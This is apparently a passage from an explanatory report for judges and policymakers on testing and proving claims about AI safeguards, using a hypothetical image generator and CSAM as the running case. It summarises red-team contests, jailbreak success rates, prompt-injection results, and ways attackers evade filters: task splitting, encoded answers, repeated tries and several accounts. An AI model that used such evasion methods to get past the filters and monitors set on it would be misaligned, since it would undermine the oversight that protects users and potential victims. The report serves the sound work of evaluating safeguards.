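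Developers can also check the training data. Tech Policy Press reports that many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data contained pictures of real abuse. Senator Cornyn, a sponsor of the PROACTIV bill, says that many companies do not screen their data for harmful material. Removing pictures of real abuse is worthwhile even if it has no effect on the model, since possessing them is a crime and each one records the abuse of a child. But clean data does not prove that a model cannot produce CSAM, because the model may combine what it learned from lawful pictures.

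Hash matching is the usual tool for finding abuse images in a large collection. Software reduces each picture to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The method is fast and spares people from looking at the pictures. Limner's maker could use it to remove known abuse images from training data and to stop users from uploading them for editing.

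Hash matching is weak evidence about what a generator produces, because a newly generated picture is in no database. A developer that cites its hash matching therefore hasn't answered a question about new images. The British government acknowledges this limit in its factsheet, which explains that border officers' scans of phones detect only material already in the national police database. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that Ofcom announced wider use of hash matching on 16 November, and that some platforms would also have to look for previously unknown material automatically.

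These methods let a company make a limited but honest statement, such as "Our input filter blocked 9,970 of 10,000 test requests. We have not tested whether the model can produce the image, because the law forbids it." A judge should not hold the missing test against a company that says this. A company that claims the output is impossible is in a much worse position, because it could not lawfully check that claim.

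Any of these tests could still produce an illegal picture by accident. The plan should therefore specify who stops the test, whom they call and how they avoid making further copies. American providers that discover apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, while a tester in Britain should contact a lawyer and the police or the IWF.

### When the developer's terms forbid the test

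Outside researchers face another obstacle even when the output is legal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) explains that AI companies' usage policies generally prohibit requests for undesirable outputs, including many legal ones. Breaking the policy also breaches the terms of service, and the company can respond by closing the account or suing. Losing the account may be the more immediate threat to a researcher halfway through a study.

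Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* compared the rules for seven AI systems, including GPT-4, Gemini and Midjourney, and called the companies' practices "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers had to either wait for approval from access programmes that often did not respond, or test without permission and risk losing their accounts. The comparison covers products from around early 2024, so anyone planning a test should read the current terms.

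Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for two commitments in an open letter that accompanied their paper, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and disclose their findings responsibly. Under a technical one, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for that research.

Companies have some good reasons to hesitate. A researcher's jailbreak looks the same as an attacker's in the logs, and anyone caught misusing Limner could claim to have been doing research. Researchers may publish a working technique before the company has repaired the fault. Vetting applicants also costs money, and exempting someone from suspension removes a safeguard. But a company with a weak product also has an incentive to keep testers out, and outsiders cannot tell from its terms which reason matters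 more.

Registration in advance would deal with the most serious of these objections. Before sending any request, a researcher could give the company or an independent reviewer a dated plan that names the accounts, surfaces and kinds of output involved. An attacker is unlikely to do this, and someone who had already been caught could not register afterwards. It would be better for someone outside the company to decide on applications, because a developer could easily choose lenient critics.

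American copyright law also used to be a worry because it prohibits bypassing certain technical protections. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Copyright Office has clarified that common techniques for testing AI do not violate this rule. This does not stop a company from enforcing its contract.

For CSAM, an outside tester needs permission from both the government and the company. Limner's maker can promise not to sue a researcher, but it cannot promise that prosecutors will not charge them. A British authorisation would give the tester a defence to a criminal charge, but it might not stop Limner's maker from closing their account. A charity that wants to test a product without its maker's help may therefore be unable to use the product, even with an authorisation.

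## What a test result proves, in numbers

Suppose the maker of Limner finds a lawful way to test its filter, sends 300 requests for a forbidden picture and gets 300 refusals. The maker can conclude that such requests probably succeed less than 1% of the time, but not that Limner cannot produce the picture.

### From "we found none" to an upper limit

Let *p* be the chance that one request yields the forbidden picture. The chance of a refusal is then 1 − *p*. If the requests are independent, the chance that Limner refuses all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would be surprising, and by convention that means a chance of 5%:

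(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a safeguard never fails in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. To lower it to one in a million, the tester needs 3 million clean trials. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. After 300 clean trials, the true rate might be zero or 0.9%, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

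The next step is to multiply the bound by the number of requests, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does with measured failure rates. If 10,000 people a day ask Limner to undress somebody, 300 clean trials are compatible with up to 100 forbidden pictures a day. Lowering that limit to one a day takes 30,000 clean trials.

Finding a failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate, but less than one might expect. After one failure in *n* trials, it is about 4.7/*n*, and after three it is about 7.8/*n*. A developer that reports one failure in 10,000 trials therefore has much better evidence of a low rate (below 0.05%) than a developer that reports none in 300.

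### When 1,600 trials count as 80

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated requests often aren't. The test plan for Limner contains 1,600 forbidden requests but only 80 different instructions, because the testers send each one 20 times. If Limner refuses everything, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/1,600, or 0.19%. But if the wording alone determines whether a request gets through, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3/80, or 3.75%. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and a cautious report would give both.

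Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the attacker would be expected to succeed at least once in about 27 scenarios. It did so in 13, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of more vulnerable scenarios.

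In a separate test of web browsing with the strongest safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Counting all 1,290 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. Counting scenarios instead gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which this attacker would succeed within ten tries, which is the safer figure to quote.

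### Repeated attempts

An attacker can simply try again. The chance of failing *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and an even chance in 69. A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts, the rate Anthropic claimed against one reported technique, would leave this 1% chance if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

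Some requests are usually much easier than others, and the formula then overstates the average success rate after many tries. Suppose half of all requests have a 2% chance of success on each try and the other half have none. The average is 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded with only 43% of the requests, and that share can never exceed 50%.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts, which is close, and 99% within 100, which is far too high.

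Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better formula for large numbers of tries. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. When the number of tries is large, each tenfold increase then multiplies the share of requests for which every try has failed by the same factor. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from 66.4% after ten tries to 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56. Applying this factor again gives a rough estimate of 21% after 1,000 tries, so the attacks would succeed on 79% of requests. In their own experiments, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method.

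They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth try. Comparing single tries can therefore put two attacks, or two products, in the wrong order.

The formula can also give too low a result, because it doesn't account for what an attacker on the fiftieth try has learned from the first 49. Account suspensions have the opposite effect, because they end the series of attempts early.

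### Replaying the other side's prompt

Suppose a safeguard has a real flaw, and a claimant's prompt gets past it 30% of the time. A defendant who tries the prompt once will get a refusal 70% of the time, and one who tries it five times will get five refusals about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The refusals that Grok's makers got when they repeated Offlimits' prompts are therefore roughly what one would expect from either an intermittent fault or a working safeguard.

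A judge can calculate how much each refusal should change her estimate that a flaw exists. Suppose the flaw would work 30% of the time, and she begins by thinking it equally likely that it exists or doesn't. One refusal should lower her estimate from 50% to 41%, and five should lower it to 14%. If the flaw does exist, it has less than a 5% chance of staying hidden through nine attempts. Getting below 5% takes 59 attempts for a flaw that works 5% of the time and 299 for one that works 1% of the time.

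These numbers hold only if the replays are independent and use the same surface, version and type of account as the original. If the defendant sends all nine replays within a minute from an account that the system has already flagged, they may count as a single trial.

The claimant's result needs the same scrutiny. If she tried once and succeeded, the flaw probably works more than 5% of the time, because a flaw that worked less often would succeed on a single try less than once in twenty. If she tried 200 times and submitted her only success, her best estimate is 0.5%. The products in these two cases are very different, so both sides should disclose every attempt.

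A company can also make a flaw look large or small by choosing how to score repeated attempts. An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all five. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses success in every try to identify attacks that work reliably, which is sensible. It would be a very misleading measure of safety, because an attacker usually needs only one success.

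### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose Limner delivers 10,000 pictures, of which ten (0.1%) are forbidden. An automated grader catches 90% of forbidden pictures (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). It therefore flags nine of the ten forbidden pictures, but also about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only nine of the roughly 109 flags are correct. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

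A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the rate of flags is the sum of the true catches and the false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Limner this is 0.00089/0.89, which gives the correct rate, 0.1%. But when failures are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the answer a lot. If the tester wrongly believes that the specificity is 99.2%, the answer becomes 0.32%. If he believes it is 98.9%, the answer is slightly below zero, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then small. *How to Correctly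 Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval to report with the corrected figure.

With only 109 flagged pictures, it is simpler for people to check them all and remove the false alarms. If they also check a random 1,000 of the 9,891 unflagged pictures and find nothing, then by the rule of three the rate among the unflagged pictures could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 30 missed pictures. The total could be anywhere from nine to 39.

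A clean result is also weaker evidence if the grader misses failures. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*ns*). Timm and colleagues found that their automated grading missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks on biology, so 300 clean trials on that subject would support a bound of 1.5% instead of 1%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated graders with human majority votes on 596 answers. Three general chat models used as graders caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. With the weakest of them, 300 clean trials would support a bound of only about 17%. A classifier trained for the task caught 97%, but about one in six of its flags was wrong.

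False alarms accumulate when an attacker makes many tries. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 tries against a perfect safeguard have a 63% chance of at least one "success", by the same formula as before. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit using 6,442 human-checked answers, found that automated graders did only slightly better than a coin flip on average in adversarial tests. It also found that attacks that rely on many tries benefited disproportionately from false alarms. A critic who says a product failed within 100 tries should therefore show the output.

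### Why random samples do not bind an attacker

The rule of three limits the failure rate among requests like those in the sample, but an attacker doesn't choose requests at random.

If one wording in ten million always defeats Limner's filter, a random sample of 3 million wordings has a 74% chance of missing it. The tester would then correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. That rate reflects how often people would stumble on the flaw by chance, so it can't be used to predict what happens once somebody has found the wording and posted it.

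*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared existing prompt-injection attacks with new ones on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

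Even thousands of failed attempts by people do not prove that an AI system cannot be misused. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a public challenge in which people sent an AI assistant 6,000 emails to try to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that another email from the same crowd would have at most a 0.05% chance of success. Willison was impressed, but notes that the result does not rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach.

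When attackers adapt, counting people is better than counting prompts. Under the Limner plan, three professionals get 20 hours each. If all three fail, the upper bound on the success rate comes from (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 63%. The result is therefore compatible with nearly two-thirds of similar professionals succeeding in the same time. Ten failures would lower the bound to 26%, and 59 would bring it below 5%. Testers who share their ideas count as fewer testers, since they are likely to overlook the same weakness. Few companies will hire 59 red-teamers for one product, so claims about skilled attackers usually have to rest partly on expert judgement.

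### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Three million trials are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from small tests. A request that a model has always refused may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance for each test request, take the ten highest values and extend the trend to a larger number of requests. Hydrologists similarly use a few decades of river records to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

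If the riskiest request's chance of causing a failure is written as 10 to a negative power, the size of that power shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the chance is 10⁻⁸ for the riskiest of 100 requests and 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest of 1,000. A test of those 1,000 requests would almost certainly record no failures. But the power has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the method predicts a chance of 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, for the riskiest of 100,000.

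Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. In most experiments they measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. They also assumed that the later requests came from the same source as the test requests and that attackers did not adapt.

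When that first assumption fails, the forecast can underestimate the risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used this kind of forecast to estimate the chance that a reply to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, would open with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors arise when real use contains a rare kind of request that the test lacks.

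In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to measure the small probabilities on which such forecasts depend. They first showed that trying each request once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

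So many tries also give the automated grader many chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would leave 63% of the requests with at least one answer marked harmful. But for another model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure was only 18%, so the grader's error rate is probably lower than one in 10,000, unless it makes more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

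To avoid so many tries, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it readily gives harmful answers, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If 200 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original is 4,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 200/(4,000 × 500), or one in 10,000. Plain sampling would need about 10,000 tries to see one such answer. Outsiders usually cannot use the method on a commercial product, because it requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could alter a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so even an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor predictor of the risk from another.

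OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will fail in ordinary use. Before release, the developer has the model respond in realistic past conversations and counts the failures. AlgeriaTech reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the method cannot reliably detect behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service with 10 million messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would occur almost 50 times a day.

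Outsiders can't see a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to predict how often its system fails. When OpenAI compared predictions from WildChat with real failure rates, 95% of the predictions were within roughly a factor of ten. That is too imprecise to verify an advertised rate of 0.1%, but it could expose a company that advertised that rate when its true rate was 5%.

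### The smallest evidence for each claim

The numbers below are minimums at 95% confidence. They assume independent trials and perfect grading, so a real test will usually need more.

| Claim | Smallest evidence that would support it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Limner can produce this picture" | One genuine picture, with a log of how the tester obtained it | A single case is enough |
| "We block at least 99% of requests of this kind" | 300 different requests of that kind, all blocked | 3/300 = 1% |
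| "Fewer than one in a million pictures we deliver are forbidden" | 3 million delivered pictures, chosen at random, with none forbidden | 3/3,000,000 |
| "Fewer than 5% of forbidden requests succeed within 100 tries" | 60 different requests, each tried 100 times without success | 3/60 = 5% |
| "The claimant's prompt works less than 30% of the time" | Nine refusals in a row, on the same surface and version | 0.7⁹ = 4% |
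| "Most professional attackers fail within 20 hours" | Five professionals who work separately and all fail | 0.5⁵ = 3% |
| "No request will become high-risk at 100 times the tested volume" | A forecast from several hundred measured requests that stays low after adding a tenfold margin; valid only if later requests resemble the test | About one forecast in seven missed by more than a factor of ten |
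| "Nobody can make Limner produce this picture" | No number of failed attempts is enough | 3/*n* never reaches zero |

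## How safeguards have held under attack, and whether impossibility can be proved

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results of attacks on one family of safeguards. It calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, and the classifiers learn from these what to block.

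Attackers have found universal jailbreaks for most of the versions that Anthropic has reported on, although the later versions seem to take more effort.

### The first constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to defeat a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They knew how the safeguards worked and could win up to $15,000. For most of the contest, they could also revise an attack once after learning which of its answers had passed. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to extract answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted achieved this.

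Anthropic usually describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours, the cautious end of its estimate. The central figure is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and it depends partly on participants' reports of their own hours. The prototype achieved this result with so many false refusals that few customers would pay for it. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot website.

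The success criterion was also demanding. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic asked for a single universal jailbreak, since an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a gap. Nine reports did contain answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues reply that making such a weapon takes many steps, so an amateur needs reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them. That is a good reason to focus on universal jailbreaks in a test about weapons, but not in a test of Limner, where one picture is enough to harm someone.

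The contest exposed two weaknesses outside the classifiers. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The highest-scoring attacks mostly exploited the automated grader, for example with very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected details.

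Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on thousands of synthetic jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. An attempt counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the expected topics, a lower threshold than in the contest. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

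The thousands of hours of failed attacks were on the prototype that refused 44% of requests, while the 0.38-point figure comes from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. Neither version supports a claim that combines the two results. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider range of weapons from the contest, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, but the red-teamers never attacked that version directly.

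In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a protected version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a technique that Anthropic judged borderline. Participants put in about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic counts 339 participants, the same number who passed the first question, so its count may leave out people who passed none.

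The public had some advantages over real attackers. An automated grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses.

The public failure is consistent with the earlier success. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they have about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The two systems and sets of questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a clean result in one contest is weak evidence of how the next will go.

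### The 2026 successor

Attackers learned to spread a forbidden request through harmless text, or to have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer would miss its meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced "exchange" classifiers, which read each answer together with the request. To save money, later versions run a cheap check on all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier.

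Paid red-teamers tried to get four AI systems to answer eight questions about weapons. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
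| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal attacks on the earlier design. The one universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. The production version withstood about 1,736 hours of attacks, except for one high-risk attack that took 30 hours to find.

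This is good evidence of improvement over the earlier design, but it isn't conclusive. At the earlier design's rate, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The data are not enough to show that the production version is harder to break than the two-stage version. Anthropic also changed the protected model between some of the tests, and changed the questions and payments for the later ones.

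Cunningham and colleagues correct the zero for the two-stage version in a footnote. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production version's zero also comes from Anthropic's own red-teaming, so a stronger team might change it too.

The production version's false refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the earlier design in their own comparison. They also compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the reduction look larger, at almost seven-eighths. They measured the 0.05% during December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", in which classifiers score real conversations without blocking anything, and some of those conversations presumably deserved a refusal.

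The drop in added computing is much clearer. The production version adds only 3.5% as much as the earlier design did. That may matter in a product liability case, because a company will find it harder to argue that a good safeguard was too expensive.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguising techniques to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one technique and to 49% with the other. Lower accuracy makes those two attacks less dangerous, but the difference between them suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

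### How long experts need

AISI attacks models from several developers, so its record is a useful check on what companies report about themselves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. It also reports that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart.

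A fortyfold increase in attack time will defeat many casual attackers. But several hours is at most about a day's work for one expert, and others can then copy the technique. AISI found the increase only for certain models and kinds of harm, so a buyer cannot assume that a new model is well protected because another company's is. Attack time also doesn't measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests.

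After reporting universal jailbreaks in February 2026, AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would help with cyberattacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, expert red-teamers found another universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

### System cards from autumn 2026

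A system card is a developer's own report on a model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes attacks on the model by outside companies that Anthropic engaged. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. Another company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 queries, both on subjects with legitimate and harmful uses.

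These are strong results for the amount of effort. But 74 hours is less than the 100 hours one attacker needed to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's exchange classifier, so Trajectory Labs could easily have missed a similar weakness. Anthropic says it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

Anthropic also reports that it found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Such a jailbreak would be easy to find and turn into an attack, be useful for many offensive tasks, and help the attacker greatly. A universal jailbreak that took a specialist a month to find might not qualify. A court should therefore not treat this narrower statement as equivalent to "we found no jailbreak".

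Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless security work because of Anthropic's wide safety margin. It blocks less than Fable 5 did but more than Claude Opus 5 does.

The same system card shows how much a result can depend on which layers are switched on. Anthropic sent single harmful requests in seven languages to the model without its production classifiers. It found that 94.67% of responses were harmless through the programming interface, with no standing instructions from Anthropic, and 99.53% were harmless with the instructions used on its website. The harmful share was about eleven times higher through the programming interface, although Anthropic grades this test strictly and counts some responses that discouraged drug use as failures.

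OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model itself, which it supplements with classifiers and later account monitoring. Those safeguards may still stop an attacker who gets past the model, so 8.5% is a poor estimate of how often the whole product fails. It also cannot be converted into hours of expert effort, so nobody can rank Astra against Anthropic's models on these figures.

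OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier tests and ran new automated attacks on Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, it also trained the model to refuse more when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk. After a day of attempted jailbreaks, outside testers may therefore face a stricter model than a new customer would, so they should record any warnings and repeat the important attempts from a fresh account if the company permits it.

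OpenAI claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. If independent tests confirm both claims, the improvement did not come simply from refusing more requests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates its cyber safeguards as "comparably robust" to those of Fable 5.1. Anthropic again found no critical-severity jailbreak and accepted more false refusals for the time being. Without the production safeguards, however, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agent tasks less often than the other models Anthropic compared, so the product's safety in this area depends heavily on the layers around the model. One of those layers sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

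The record shows that attacks on the best-protected systems are becoming more expensive, but not that they are disappearing. Some tests now end without a universal jailbreak, including those by Timm and colleagues on two leading chatbots, but a more determined team has often found one later. The trend is also uneven, since Timm and colleagues could still jailbreak Grok 4.5 cheaply.

### Three theorems about the limits of safeguards

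If attacks are becoming harder but not impossible, a developer might hope to prove mathematically that some future safeguard cannot fail. Several researchers have tried to show that no such proof is possible. Their results are theorems, so they hold whenever their assumptions do, but a real product may not meet those assumptions.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf and colleagues consider a model without filters around it. They describe the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. They assume that training has left the bad part with some weight above zero, and that certain text is consistently more typical of the bad part than of the good one. Under these assumptions, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour almost as strongly as if the good part were absent.

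An example with invented numbers shows why rarity is a weak defence. Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million and is twice as likely as the good part to produce each sentence of a prompt. After 20 such sentences, the two parts have about equal weight, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. After 30, the bad part has 99.9% of the weight. If the developer makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only ten more sentences.

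The theorem proves that such a prompt exists but does not give an attacker a practical way to find it. The mixture may also be a poor description of a real model. A language model normally gives every sequence of words some tiny probability, but that alone does not mean it contains a distinct bad part that a prompt can strengthen. The theorem also does not cover a filter that detects the strange prompt or blocks the answer.

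*LLM Censorship*, a 2023 paper by Glukhov and colleagues, argues that a filter cannot prevent a harmful result if it judges each exchange separately and the attacker can split the task into parts the filter permits, then combine the answers. To prevent the result, the filter would also have to block those parts, many of which have innocent uses. Glukhov and colleagues add that a model able to follow instructions for encoding its answers can hide their meaning from a filter that reads only the answers. This weakness led Anthropic to build exchange classifiers.

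The Trajectory Labs tests of Fable 5.1 include a practical example of splitting. Anthropic describes ten attempts in which the testers broke a task into defensive or educational requests without telling the model the target or overall aim. Six produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers obtained one only with help from a second, weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Fable 5.1's safeguards had blocked the requests that stated the objective.

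Anthropic therefore does not count these cases as failures of Fable 5.1, and expects that weaker models would have produced comparable results unaided. That is reasonable if the material was as generic as Anthropic describes. But the cases also illustrate the theorem, because a company can enforce its policy on every request and still contribute to the result the policy is meant to prevent.

Someone who can split a weapons project into innocent questions, recognise wrong answers and assemble the right ones already has much of the expertise that the safeguard is meant to withhold. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no memory, but OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at considering several conversations together. A user can weaken that defence by using several accounts, but this takes more work. For Limner, splitting would mean using other software to assemble the forbidden picture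 from harmless pieces. The victim would be no better off, even though the statement "Limner did not produce this picture" could be true.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues study outside filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. They show that under standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the existence of puzzles that nobody can solve quickly, some models will respond to harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the answers is too hard, and conclude that safety cannot come only from filters that have no access to the model's internals.

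The theorem applies only to some models. It does not show that Claude, Grok or any other commercial product is one of them, or that ordinary attackers use prompts of this kind. In practice, Anthropic's small classifiers block the great majority of attacks on much larger models. The theorem also does not cover a filter as powerful as the model, although such a filter might double the cost of every answer.

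Reading the model's internal calculations may take less computation than running a separate classifier. The first check in Anthropic's production version is a probe that does this. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On stored jailbreak attempts, their probe outperformed the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger. The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. These results come from one collection of attacks and do not prove that the combination always works.

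A claimant should not offer any of these theorems as proof that a particular product fails. They are more useful for questioning a company that claims to have proved its system safe. A judge can ask whether the proof covers long and unusual prompts, tasks split across accounts, and inputs that the filter cannot interpret.

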